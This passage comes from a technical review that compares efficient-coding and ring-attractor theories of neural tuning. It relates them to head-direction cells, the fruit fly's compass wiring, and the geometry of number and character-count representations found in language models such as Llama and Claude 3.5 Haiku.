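The budget fixes the number of neurons, ∫ d(s) ds = N, and the average total number of spikes, ∫ p(s) g(s) ds = R. At the best allocation, moving a little density from one value to another can't help, so the benefit of extra density must be the same everywhere. Differentiating p(s) ln(d²g) with respect to d gives that benefit as 2p(s)/d(s), so the density must be proportional to the prior. For the gain, both the benefit, p(s)/g(s), and the cost in spikes, p(s), are proportional to the prior, which cancels. The optimum is

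d(s) = N p(s),  g(s) = R

All neurons then cover equal shares of the probability and have the same average firing rate. Substituting these values gives J(s) ≈ c R N² p(s)². The discrimination threshold, the smallest change an observer can reliably detect, is therefore at best proportional to 1/p(s).

Listing a preferred value, a width and a peak rate for each of N curves takes 3N numbers. The theory replaces them with a template, a prior and the two totals N and R. The descriptions in the first section were shorter than the full list only when the widths and spacing were regular. Under this theory, irregular widths and spacing require no extra numbers as long as they follow the prior, which a researcher can measure from the environment or a training text without recording any units.

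### A hundred units for values from 1 to 1,000

Take 100 units and a variable that runs from 1 to 1,000, with a prior proportional to 1/s. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91, so the prior is p(s) = 1/(6.91 s), and the optimal bank has

d(s) = 14.5/s,  D(s) = 33.3 log₁₀ s

D rises by 33.3 whenever s grows tenfold, so about 33 units cover each of the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and 100 to 1,000. Each preferred value is about 7% larger than the last. Ganguli and Simoncelli illustrate their theory with a Gaussian template whose standard deviation is 0.55 of the spacing. With that template, a curve's width at half its height is about 9% of the unit's preferred value, or 0.9 for a unit that prefers 10 and 45 for one that prefers 500.

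If the bank fires ten spikes in total per observation, the standard deviation of an unbiased decoder is at least 1.2% of the value. This is Weber's law, under which the smallest noticeable change is a fixed proportion of the starting value. An evenly spaced bank with the same template and number of spikes would have a standard deviation of 1.7 everywhere. It would be more precise above 145, but only 28% of values are that high, and it would hardly distinguish 1 from 3. The stretched bank carries about 2.2 bits more per observation, as calculated from the lower bound on the standard deviation.

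Weber's law depends on the objective as well as the prior. Minimising the mean squared error, instead of maximising information, makes the best density proportional to the square root of p(s). The three tenfold ranges then get about 7, 22 and 71 units, because a 5% error at 900 produces a far larger squared error than a 5% error at 9. Thresholds grow only as the fourth root of s. Monotonic curves need a separate solution. Under the information objective, their density still follows the prior, but units that respond from low values upwards should have lower gains because they fire for almost every stimulus.

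Spacing the units by the prior also makes Bayesian decoding simpler. Ganguli and Simoncelli's decoder computes the likelihood of the observed spike counts at each unit's preferred value, then averages the preferred values, weighted by those likelihoods. Common values have more units near them, so they count for more in the average, and the decoder needs no separate prior. This works only for the information-maximising bank. In simulations with low firing rates, the decoder's mean squared error was within 1% of a full Bayesian decoder's with as few as ten neurons. When ten neurons fired up to ten spikes each, its error was 25% larger than the full decoder's.

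### Tests on hearing and vision

Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016) tested the theory in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* by comparing environmental statistics, published neural recordings from cats and monkeys, and human discrimination thresholds. They covered five variables: sound frequency, the rate at which a sound's loudness fluctuates, edge orientation, the fineness of a visual pattern, and speed of motion. They estimated the priors for the first four from almost four hours of sound recordings and 816 images of natural scenes. The neural recordings covered between 76 and 553 cells for each variable.

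The predicted thresholds closely matched the human ones, and tuning curves were generally narrower where values were more common. For the four variables with measured widths in the main comparison, the predictions explained 40% to 69% of the variance in width. This was at least 93% of the variance explained by the best-fitting power law, which had two more free parameters. The peak rates the researchers examined varied widely but were not systematically related to the preferred value, as constant gain requires. Predictions based on minimising discrimination error fitted the data much less well.

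The evidence for the density itself is weaker. The distribution of preferred values was closer to the prediction than to a uniform distribution, but it deviated systematically from the prediction. Ganguli and Simoncelli suggest that electrodes sample some kinds of cell more than others. The cells also came from many animals, and the thresholds from another species. Speed is a weaker test than the other four, because its prior came from applying the theory's own formula to the human thresholds. It can show that neurons and perception agree, but not that either matches the environment.

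Most of these cells also respond to more than one variable. *Efficient sensory coding of multidimensional stimuli* (Yerxa, Kee and colleagues, 2020) showed that the density of tuning curves should still be proportional to probability in several dimensions. But when the variables depend on one another, the running total of the prior no longer gives the stretching, and the shapes of the curves become much harder to predict. The results also suggest that tuning-curve properties such as gain and width are not all equally useful for judging a population's efficiency.

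### The width of head-direction curves

Head-direction cells present a more basic difficulty, because their tuning curves are far wider than the width that maximizes Fisher information. Fisher information keeps increasing as curves become narrower, until gaps open between them, so the best width shrinks as the number of cells grows. In the MIT lecture slides *Fisher Information, neural population codes, and the grid code*, Fiete concludes that Fisher information doesn't govern the tuning of these cells, since their curves are wide and the population encodes a single angle. The slides use about 2,000 cells as an example. Evenly spaced, these would be 0.18° apart, and with the Gaussian template their curves would be 0.23° wide at half height. The triangles that Taube and colleagues fitted in rats are about 42° wide by the same measure. *A novel somatosensory spatial navigation system outside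 the hippocampal formation* reports an average of 68° for head-direction cells in another part of the cortex.

Part of the answer may be that Fisher information is misleading when there are few spikes, as Ganguli and Simoncelli acknowledge. If each of the 2,000 narrow units peaked at 40 spikes per second, the bank would fire about 55 spikes per second in total. It would fire none in a third of 20-millisecond windows, leaving a decoder no information about the heading. Broad curves avoid these silent windows but use many more spikes.

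These circuits also have to hold a direction in memory and update it, which the theory leaves out. *Theoretical principles explain the structure of the insect head direction circuit* proves that, among the activity patterns that could encode direction in an insect's ring of neurons, a broad sinusoidal one resists noise best, provided the connections between the neurons are also sinusoidal. The anatomy of locusts and fruit flies agrees with that prediction. This objection doesn't affect the rule that density follows the prior, because Ganguli and Simoncelli assume the amount of overlap between curves rather than derive it. But it shows that the theory can't predict a bank's widths from the number of units alone.

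### Numbers, durations and distances in language models

Text also has a prior, because small numbers appear in it more often than large ones. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether this prior shapes a model's internal activity, mainly using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The test values were 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 km. Cacioli placed each value in five sentences, averaged the activations over the sentences to get one vector per value, and tested whether the distance between two vectors depends on the difference between the values or between their logarithms.

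The logarithm fitted better in all 96 combinations of model, kind of quantity and layer. In Llama's best layers for numbers, it explained 83% to 88% of the variance in the distances, while the plain difference explained 14% to 32%. The logarithm also fitted better for numbers in a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and in Llama before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests.

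The 96 combinations are not independent evidence, though, because each layer mostly carries forward the previous layer's output. The linear scale is also a weak alternative to test against, because it puts 1 and 100 about as far apart as 100 and 200, which is unlikely to match how anyone uses numbers. Cacioli acknowledges that the main comparison, which uses only the rank order of distances, can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth compressions.

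To estimate the prior, Cacioli counted about six million integers in 500,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Their frequency fell as n^−0.77. Cacioli treats this as close enough to 1/s, because the theory supposedly gives approximately logarithmic compression for any exponent between 0.5 and 1.5. The derivation is less forgiving. If p(s) is proportional to s^−α and α is less than 1, adding up the density gives

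D(s) ∝ s^(1−α) − 1

which is a power law. It becomes a logarithm only as α approaches 1, so an exponent of 0.77 predicts a map with an exponent of about 0.23. The table shows how much this matters for an optimal bank of 100 units.

| Prior | Optimal map | Units from 1 to 10 | Units from 10 to 100 | Units from 100 to 1,000 | Rise in threshold from 10 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s^−1 | log s | 33 | 33 | 33 | 100-fold |
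| s^−0.77 | s^0.23 | 18 | 30 | 52 | 35-fold |
| s^−0.5 | s^0.5 | 7 | 22 | 71 | 10-fold |

When Cacioli fitted a power law to the distances between number vectors, the exponent was about 0.01 in all three instruction-tuned models, which is practically a logarithm. The models therefore compress large numbers more than the theory predicts from OpenWebText. This may be because OpenWebText differs from the text that trained them. The fit may also exaggerate the compression, because it includes pairs of numbers that are far apart. Precision depends on the distance along the curve on which the vectors lie, and if that curve bends back on itself, the straight-line distance between its ends understates the distance along it. Training also may not maximise information about numbers. Cacioli's result supports strong compression but doesn't confirm the theory's formula.

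The link to behaviour is weaker still. Cacioli asked the models to compare quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the larger quantity was 5% bigger to 89% when it was three times as big. Its Weber fraction, the proportional difference it needed to tell two quantities apart, was 0.20, which is within the human range, but the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's accuracy followed the absolute difference between the quantities rather than their ratio. Mistral also scored 50% on ordinary pairs of digits, and its answers depended on position, so it may have failed at the question format rather than at comparing quantities. Llama and Mistral were at chance on durations and distances, perhaps because the questions mixed units such as minutes and hours. Cacioli had planned to repeat the tests with a single unit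 if this happened, but did not.

Cacioli also shifted Llama's activations along a direction that predicts the logarithm of the number. In an early layer, where the logarithmic pattern was modest, this changed the probability of an answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about four times the effect of a random direction. In a later layer, where the pattern was strongest, it had barely more effect than a random direction. A logarithmic pattern in the averages is therefore not enough to show how a model compares numbers. The model may still use the later geometry, because shifting activity along a straight line can take it off a curved path.

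### Why Haiku's curve ripples

Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts along a curve that bends through six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the curve's shape to limited space. If the model placed 150 counts along a straight line, far enough apart to distinguish neighbours despite noise, the vectors for high counts would be much longer than those for low ones. Transformers also rescale their activations, which largely removes differences in length. Giving each count its own dimension would avoid these problems but take up 150 dimensions. A curve through a few dimensions can keep neighbouring counts distinguishable without making any vector very long.

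Their toy case shows why such a curve ripples. It has 150 unit vectors for points around a circle, each similar to its near neighbours and orthogonal to the rest. A table of their similarities has a band of high values along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Reproducing the table exactly takes about 150 dimensions. The best five-dimensional approximation keeps the table's five eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

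The table stays the same if every point moves one place around the circle, and the eigenvectors of any such table are waves. The first is constant, the next two are a cosine and sine that go round once, and the two after that go round twice. A narrow band contains these waves in nearly equal strength. If the strengths were exactly equal, two points separated by an angle Δ would have the similarity

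K(Δ) = (1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5

The similarity is 1 when the points coincide and falls to 0 when they are 72° apart. It then drops to −0.25 near 104°, returns to 0 at 144° and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. This ringing, which also appeared in the responses of Haiku's probes, comes from leaving out the faster waves, which would have cancelled the unwanted similarities. In space, the curve ripples because the waves that go round twice add a wobble to the circle. Haiku's mean activity vectors, its probe weights and the directions of its count features all show similar ringing. The unwanted similarities do little harm in the attention heads that compare counts with line widths, because attention exponentiates its scores, which widens the gap between the best match and the rest.

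Ripples also appeared in a simulation that did not involve computing eigenvectors. Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the others. The points settled into a rippled loop. Narrowing the range of attraction or adding dimensions made the loop curve more.

However, this shape is optimal only for the chosen target. The researchers chose the banded table and the number of dimensions, and they matched the range of attraction to the error of Haiku's probes. The toy model also treats every point on the circle alike, so it can't explain why Haiku's count features widen as the count grows. Efficient coding could explain the widening if low counts are more common, which is plausible because every line includes low counts but only long lines reach 100. If all 28 line widths in the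 test set supplied equal amounts of text, counts near 15 would be about 5.6 times as common as counts near 100, so features near 100 should be about 5.6 times as wide as those near 15. But the relevant prior comes from Haiku's training text, and Gurnee and colleagues didn't compare the feature widths with that text's statistics.

### Word statistics as a rival explanation

A similar rippled curve can arise without anyone specifying which values should be easy to distinguish. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, begin with how often words appear near one another. They study word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of model that learns one vector per word from the table

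M_ij ≈ ln( P_ij / (P_i P_j) )

where P_ij is how often words i and j occur together and P_i is how often word i occurs at all. Such models learn the leading eigenvectors of this table. In English text, how often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them. Moving every month forward by one therefore leaves their part of the table nearly unchanged, and its eigenvectors are again waves.

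Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the interval, which lets them predict the size of each wave. When the fall-off is slow and the cycle contains many words, the variance of each pair of waves is proportional to 1/n², where n is the number of times the waves repeat over the cycle. The first pair, which forms a plain circle, accounts for about 61% of the variance, and the first three pairs together account for about 83%. The pairs after the first produce the ripples. Years don't wrap around, so they give an open curve with slightly different waves. The predicted shapes closely match both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models.

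When Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from the table, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in calendar order. Seasonal words make this possible. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and many such words together indicate the time of year. A handful of strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

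Both explanations of ripples use the same mathematics, but they differ on where the similarity table comes from. Gurnee and colleagues treat it as representing what the model needs to distinguish, while Karkada and colleagues treat it as already present in the text. The second account works well for months and years, which are words, but applies less directly to character counts, because no word means "42 characters into this line". Haiku has to calculate the count from the lengths of earlier tokens before the count can have a geometry.

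The two theories also differ on the role of frequency. In efficient coding, the density of units depends on how common each value is. In the table M, dividing by P_i and P_j removes the overall frequency of each word. If the co-occurrence of two numbers depended on their ratio, the co-occurrence account would give a logarithmic arrangement whether the frequency of numbers fell as n^−0.77 or n^−1. It could therefore explain why Cacioli's models are more logarithmic than the efficient-coding formula predicts. Counting how often pairs of numbers appear in the same documents would show whether their co-occurrence depends on their ratio. A stronger test would be to train small models on texts that make some values more common but leave M unchanged. Efficient coding predicts that precision would shift towards the common values, while the co-occurrence account predicts little change.

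### Noise and cost in a network without randomness

Efficient coding has an optimum because neurons are noisy and spikes are limited. A language model's activations are deterministic for a given text, so with no other source of variation, even a tiny difference between two activations can distinguish two values. Without noise, the variance in the formula for Fisher information is zero, so the formula gives no finite answer. The theory can therefore apply to a language model only if something else limits precision.

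One candidate is the variation between texts, which the previous section proposed as the replacement for Poisson noise. Ganguli and Simoncelli give a version of the formula for correlated noise that suits it better:

J(s) = f′(s)ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ f′(s)

Here f′ is the vector of slopes and Σ is the covariance of the activations among texts that share the value s. Researchers can measure both for features or for the whole residual stream. However, some of the variation in Σ may be useful information about another variable. This variation is noise only to a later component that needs s and can't separate it from the other variable.

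Models also have limited space. A model has a fixed number of dimensions for everything it represents, so directions for different features overlap and interfere. Some artificial networks have a capacity limit by design. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) built a vision network in which every layer keeps only the strongest principal components of its input. The network learned from 10,000 unlabelled images, and people could easily recognise its features. Participants correctly matched groups of images to the features 87% of the time, against 68% for an untrained copy. This is efficient coding in a broader sense, because the method favours the features that vary most and does not predict the density of tuning curves.

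Uneven precision can also appear in a network without noise or a shortage of units. *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* (Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how much each layer of several image classifiers changed when an edge turned slightly. The trained networks were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical, the most common orientations in photographs, and untrained networks lacked this pattern. Training on images rotated by 45° moved some of this sensitivity towards the diagonals, but some stayed near horizontal and vertical because these networks process images on square grids. The result was cleaner for colour, where shifting every hue in the training images by 90° shifted the network's sensitivity to hue to match. Cacioli's study lacks this kind of intervention on the prior.

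Benjamin and colleagues trace the effect to the order in which networks learn. They analysed a simple linear network trained to reproduce its input image. A network that did this perfectly would be equally sensitive to every pattern. But gradient descent, the usual training method, learns the patterns with the greatest variance first, at a speed proportional to each pattern's standard deviation in the data. If training stops early, the network remains more sensitive to the patterns it learned first. In this account, limited training is the constraint that shapes the code, rather than a limited number of spikes. *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025) cautions that the persistence and generality of such codes also depend on the network's structure.

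Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring precision at successive stages of a language model's training. If common values are more precise only because the model learned them first, the difference should shrink as training continues and rare values catch up. If the cause is limited space, the difference should persist and be larger in models with fewer dimensions. To establish the rule d(s) = N p(s), researchers would also have to measure the prior in the training text and check that precision rises in proportion to it.

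## Ring-attractor theory and the evidence from wiring and weights

Efficient-coding theory predicts where tuning curves should lie, but it treats each unit as a separate detector. Head-direction cells act on one another, and they keep firing for the current heading in darkness. The leading explanation is the ring attractor, a recurrent network whose stable states form a circle. Skaggs and colleagues (1995) and Zhang (1996) developed the model for head direction, and Ben-Yishai and colleagues (1995) proposed a similar network for orientation in the visual cortex. Because the theory specifies how the units should connect, researchers can test it against the wiring as well as the responses.

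### How a ring holds and moves a bump

The units are connected in a ring, ordered by preferred angle. Each unit excites units with similar preferred angles and inhibits the rest. Kakaria and de Bivort (2017) point out in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* that neighbours on the ring need not lie next to each other in the brain.

Suppose a landmark briefly drives the units that prefer angles near 90°. These units excite one another, so they stay active after the landmark disappears, and they keep the other units silent by inhibiting them. This leaves a bump of activity at 90°. The wiring is the same all the way around the ring, so a bump can persist equally well at any other angle.

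To follow a turn, the network needs units that respond to both heading and turning speed. One group of these units sends its output slightly clockwise of its input, and another sends it slightly counterclockwise. When the animal turns clockwise, the first group becomes more active and excites the bump's clockwise edge. Inhibition then silences the opposite edge, so the bump moves clockwise.

Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, use a standard rate equation for a ring of N units:

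τ dh_j/dt = −h_j + (1/N) Σ_k w_jk r_k + c,  r_k = max(0, h_k)

Here h_j is the total input to unit j, r_k is the firing rate of unit k, w_jk is the weight from unit k to unit j, and c is a constant input that every unit receives. The time constant τ is 0.1 seconds in their simulations. Without feedback, any difference between the units would fade within a few tenths of a second, so a longer memory has to come from the weights:

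w_jk = J₀ + J₁ cos(θ_j − θ_k)

J₀ is negative and provides the broad inhibition. J₁ is positive and provides the local excitation, but the cosine also adds inhibition between units whose preferred angles are more than 90° apart.

### From N² weights to two numbers

In the compass example, weights that depended only on the angle between two units reduced 144 numbers to seven. The cosine rule needs only two, J₀ and J₁, for a ring of any size. It also simplifies the network's activity, because

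cos(θ_j − θ_k) = cos θ_j cos θ_k + sin θ_j sin θ_k

The feedback to unit j is therefore

J₀A + J₁(C cos θ_j + S sin θ_j)

where A is the average firing rate, and C and S are the averages of r_k cos θ_k and r_k sin θ_k. However many units the ring has, its feedback depends on only these three numbers. In the language of linear algebra, the weight matrix has rank three. The point (C, S) lies in the direction of the population vector. In effect, the ring decodes its own activity and feeds back a cosine-shaped input centred on the answer.

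For turns, Noorman and colleagues add a second set of weights, v sin(θ_j − θ_k), where v is the velocity signal. With x for the difference between preferred angles, the two sets combine into one shifted cosine:

J₁ cos x + v sin x = √(J₁² + v²) cos(x − δ),  tan δ = v/J₁

The feedback now peaks at an angle δ ahead of the bump. The bump moves towards this peak, which stays ahead of it throughout the turn. In a large ring, the bump moves at v/(τJ₁) radians per second. With J₁ = 4 and v = 0.4, that is one radian (about 57°) per second.

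### Fine tuning, drift and a ring of four

Noorman and colleagues proved that a ring of four neurons can hold every angle if J₁ has exactly the right value. Theorists had long assumed that an accurate ring needs many neurons, because a small one would hold only a few angles.

The four-unit bank from the decoding section, with preferred angles of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, shows how. Set J₀ = −2, J₁ = 4 and c = 1. After division by N, each unit excites itself with a weight of 0.5, inhibits its two neighbours with a weight of 0.5, and inhibits the opposite unit with a weight of 1.5. Suppose the units at 0° and 90° fire at rates of 1.5 and 0.5 while the others are silent. Their inputs are

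unit at 0°: 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.5
unit at 90°: −0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 1 = 0.5

The other two units receive −1.5 and −0.5 and stay silent, so the pattern reproduces itself. Any other pair of rates that adds up to 2, such as 1 and 1, would also persist. These pairs cover every population-vector angle from 0° to 90°. At 90°, the unit at 0° falls silent just as the unit at 180° reaches its threshold, so the units at 90° and 180° become the next active pair. The full circle therefore consists of four line attractors (continuous rows of stable states) joined end to end.

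If J₁ is 10% too low, at 3.6, the difference between the two active units shrinks. A bump that starts at 18° drifts to about 34° after one second and 43° after three, then settles at 45°. If J₁ is 10% too high, the difference grows and the bump reaches 0° in under a second. In both cases, the ring can hold only four angles.

A mistuned ring also follows turns badly. Below a threshold velocity v_t, the bump gets stuck at one of the stable angles. Above the threshold it moves unevenly, and Noorman and colleagues estimate the ratio of its slowest to its fastest speed as

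(v − v_t) / (v + v_t)

At twice the threshold velocity, the bump moves three times as fast at some angles as at others. At ten times the threshold, its slowest speed is still 82% of its fastest.

A ring of N units has N − 3 exact values of J₁. For six units they are 2.4, 4 and 12, which produce bumps supported by four, three and two active units. The range of J₁ around each value that keeps drift acceptably small grows in proportion to N, as does the ring's resistance to noise. Small rings can be as accurate as large ones, but they need more precise weights. Large rings also need tuning, because irregular connections leave the bump with favoured angles.

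Noorman and colleagues tested whether a real ring drifts in this way by imaging the heading cells of ten flies as they walked on a floating ball in darkness. If the fly's ring could hold only 8 or 16 angles, the bump should have crept towards them whenever the fly stood still. The drift was usually close to zero and showed no sign of favoured angles. In several flies the bump also followed slow turns well, though accuracy varied between flies, perhaps because of the ball. The bump drifted less than the model predicts, so the flies' neurons may hold a signal in some other way. The experiment therefore doesn't show that flies tune their weights so finely.

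Kakaria and de Bivort simulated 60 spiking neurons with connections inferred from light microscopy of the fly, and obtained ring-attractor behaviour over a wide range of synapse strengths. Their network formed a single bump, followed a moving stimulus and kept some activity in darkness, where the bump sometimes shifted by itself. This is a weaker property than holding the bump still at every angle, which may still need tuning even if rough weights are enough to form a bump.

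Brains can tune at least one similar circuit. Fish and primates keep their eyes still between movements with a network that stores horizontal eye position along a line of stable states. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* describes experiments in which drugs weakened this network's feedback and the stored position then leaked away. Training with an artificially slipping visual scene could also strengthen or weaken the feedback, which suggests that the circuit uses visual errors to correct its drift. An electron-microscope reconstruction shows that cells in the network excite others on the same side of the brain and mostly inhibit those on the opposite side, which agrees with the model.

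The ring model can also explain part of a tuning curve's width. Ji, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation*, gave the model's neurons adaptation, a gradual drop in response to steady input. Adaptation weakens the bump at its current position, and together with the theta rhythm it makes the bump sweep about 17° to the left and right of the head's direction on alternate theta cycles. Cells that take part in the sweeps should then have broader tuning curves, because the bump reaches them when the head points further from their preferred direction. In recordings from the rodent thalamus, the 30 cells that tended to fire on alternate cycles had broader curves than 153 other head-direction cells. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, added a goal signal to this model and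 confirmed several of its predictions in rats' place cells.

### The wiring of the fly's compass

Nobody has yet mapped the connections between head-direction cells in a mammal, because the cells are spread over several brain areas and are hard to sort into types. In the fruit fly, each type has a recognisable shape and a known position. The fly's main heading cells, called EPG cells, extend into a doughnut-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body and form a physical ring there, with each cell occupying a wedge of about 22.5°.

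In *The neuroanatomical ultrastructure and function of a biological ring attractor*, Turner-Evans, Jensen and colleagues (2020) traced selected neurons through electron-microscope images of a whole fly brain and marked the synapses between them. They also measured gene activity to determine which cells excite and which inhibit. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* later mapped the wiring more completely and confirmed the same loops around the ring.

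| Cells | Main connections | Role |
|---|---|---|
| EPG | Excite one another within a wedge, and excite the PEN1, PEG and Δ7 cells | Carry the bump |
| PEN1 | Receive input from EPG cells and excite EPG cells a step further round the ring | Shift the bump during turns |
| PEG and PEN2 | Form a loop from EPG to PEG to PEN2 and back to EPG | Sustain the bump in darkness |
| Δ7 | Receive input from EPG cells at many headings and inhibit EPG cells at distant ones | Stabilise the bump |
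| Visual ring neurons | Inhibit EPG cells | Tie the bump to landmarks |

The PEN1 cells closely match the model's velocity units, responding to both heading and turning speed. The EPG cells also reach a second structure, the protocerebral bridge. PEN1 cells on the right side of the bridge connect back to the ring with a clockwise shift, and those on the left with a counterclockwise shift. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* had proposed this arrangement before the synapses were known.

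Turner-Evans and colleagues then silenced the cell types one at a time. When they blocked the EPG cells' output, the bump disappeared, and activity rose around the whole ring whenever the fly turned. EPG cells therefore help to create the bump rather than just copying it from elsewhere. Silencing PEN2 cells nearly abolished the bump in darkness, but it returned when the fly could see a bright stripe. Blocking the Δ7 cells left a bump of normal width that moved erratically, so these cells can't be the only source of inhibition. According to *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, one earlier model relied on Δ7 cells for inhibition and another on ring neurons.

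The wiring also offers a test of the cosine rule. In the connectome, each Δ7 cell has a profile of synapse counts from EPG cells, and a cosine fits the average of these profiles well when they are aligned by their peaks. In a simulation, the Δ7 cells turned even activity confined to one part of the bridge into a cosine-shaped pattern, but the simulation ignored thresholds and the many synapses between Δ7 cells. Other evidence counts against cosine-shaped inhibition across the ring as a whole. In the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Vivek Jayaraman describes inhibition as apparently uniform, because using a laser to replace a bump with a new one took as much power at 90° as at 180°. The two findings are compatible if other cells provide enough uniform inhibition to mask the cosine-shaped part.

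However, synapse counts do not directly measure synaptic strength. Turner-Evans and colleagues expected visual ring neurons to inhibit some EPG cells more than others, but the counts were nearly constant over the part of the ring they traced, even though the cells' activity showed signs of uneven inhibition. They had also identified only about 60% of the inputs in the two main structures and 40% of the outputs.

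Biswas, Stanoev and colleagues (2024), in *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics*, asked whether the measured synapse counts could produce a ring that holds every angle. They grouped the EPG cells into eight units and made the EPG and Δ7 connections perfectly symmetrical around the ring. They converted synapse counts into connection strengths using four adjustable scaling factors, one for each combination of sending and receiving cell type. In an exact ring, the weights must sustain both an activity pattern that is symmetrical about the bump's centre and one that is antisymmetrical. Adding different amounts of the antisymmetrical pattern to the symmetrical one moves the bump continuously between neighbouring units.

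Three kinds of network met these conditions and reproduced the observed EPG activity, but they predicted activity in different Δ7 cells. The connectome therefore narrows the possible mechanisms but does not identify a single one. The researchers also imposed the symmetry by averaging away differences between parts of the ring that would cause drift in the model. The fly evidence is strong on which cells connect and in which direction, but much weaker on whether the weights are precise enough for a true continuum of stable states.

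### Trained networks with the same pattern of weights

Artificial networks can develop this wiring through training. In 2020, Cueva and colleagues trained recurrent networks to track heading from angular velocity. The networks developed two groups of units that resemble the fly's EPG and PEN cells. One group was tuned mainly to heading, and the other to both heading and turning direction. Heading units tended to excite each other if their preferred angles were similar and inhibit each other if they were far apart, while the velocity-sensitive units had shifted connections. The researchers had not built in a ring, but the networks were recurrent, like the fly's circuit, so they could settle into stable states.

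The same weight pattern also appears without recurrence, in the curve neurons of the image classifier InceptionV1. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata et al., 2021) examined the weights from one layer's curve neurons to the next layer's. Neurons that prefer similar orientations have excitatory connections, and those that prefer opposite orientations have inhibitory ones. Each connection is a small grid of weights covering different positions in the image, so under the difference rule, if both neurons' preferred orientations turn by 30°, the grid has to turn by 30° too. A square grid can do this exactly only in steps of 90°, so the rule is approximate. Because these weights pass a signal forward only once, they sharpen the response to a curve but can't hold it after the image has gone.

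### How Haiku compares two counts

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attention heads compare the character count directly with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues call them boundary heads.

An attention head multiplies the residual stream of the current token by one matrix, W_Q, and that of each earlier token by another, W_K. The dot product of the results determines how much the head attends to that earlier token. Information about line width is present at the line-break tokens, so the relevant score is

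score(i, k) = (W_Q p_i) · (W_K q_k)

where p_i is the probe vector for a count of i characters and q_k is the probe vector for a line width of k. If both quantities lay on a circle, with an angle of a per character, a head could rotate one relative to the other and obtain

score(i, k) = cos(a(k − i − ε))

This is the same shifted cosine that moves the bump in the ring model, except that the offset ε is fixed instead of following a velocity signal. The score is highest when the count is ε characters below the line width, whatever that width is. The head therefore attends to the line break when the end of the line is near.

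If the model represented counts and widths as numbers along one dimension, the dot product of a count i and a width k would be proportional to i × k. For any given width, the score would keep rising with the count instead of peaking at the end of the line.

In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the two sets of probe vectors peaks where i equals k, but reaches only about 0.25. Inside a boundary head, it peaks where i is slightly smaller than k and reaches almost 1. A random head in the same layer shows almost no structure. Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the boundary head because a feature for counts of 35 to 50 strongly affected its attention to a feature for previous lines of 40 to 60 characters.

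The rise to almost 1 is less informative than it looks, because if a head uses only two dimensions, its two curves are likely to share many directions, and every shared direction gives a cosine similarity of 1 under any rotation. Cosine similarity also ignores the lengths of the vectors, which affect the head's attention. The best-matching width is better evidence. It stays a little above the count across the plotted range, from 40 to 150 characters, which shows that the comparison depends mainly on the difference k − i, as the weights do in the ring model.

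Three boundary heads in the same layer have different offsets, and their responses peak at different distances from the end of the line. One head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, the second's when 10 to 20 remain, and the third's when 5 to 15 remain. Each output lies nearly on a straight line, but their sum follows a curve in two dimensions, with the distances spaced evenly along it. The heads that do the comparison therefore tile the distances, as features do. Other layers contain similar sets of about three heads.

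Haiku uses a different method in a later step, when it compares its estimate of the characters remaining with the length of the next word. Near the end of the network, the two quantities lie in almost perpendicular subspaces and curve only moderately, so the model can separate "fits" from "doesn't fit" with a flat boundary. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average activations, and it ranked a real case that needed a line break above one that did not 91% of the time. The decision depends on the difference between the two quantities, but Haiku doesn't need a rotation to compute it, so a search for rotated curves alone would miss this step.

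### Counting without an attractor

Haiku's counting task resembles the fly's heading task because both require a running total of small steps. But the fly's ring updates its previous state, so errors carry forward, while Haiku estimates the count afresh at each token from the earlier tokens in the line.

Gurnee and colleagues found that five attention heads in the first layer compute much of the character count for the current line. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends to the previous line break. It then spreads its attention over recent tokens, and different heads switch at different points. How much the heads attend to the line break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains. Each head's output converts this into characters at about four per token, adjusting when recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. Each output lies almost along a straight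 line, and their sum forms the curve that represents the count. The five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 for eleven heads across the first two layers.

A ring attractor applies the same weights repeatedly, so activity returns to the ring after a disturbance. In one forward pass, a transformer applies each layer once, and each layer has different weights, so nothing in this process corresponds to a bump settling into place. Later layers could still correct some errors, and the second layer does sharpen the count, but a smooth curve of activations isn't evidence that these layers return stray activity to the curve. The theory's predictions about persistence, drift and threshold velocity therefore don't apply to Haiku's count.

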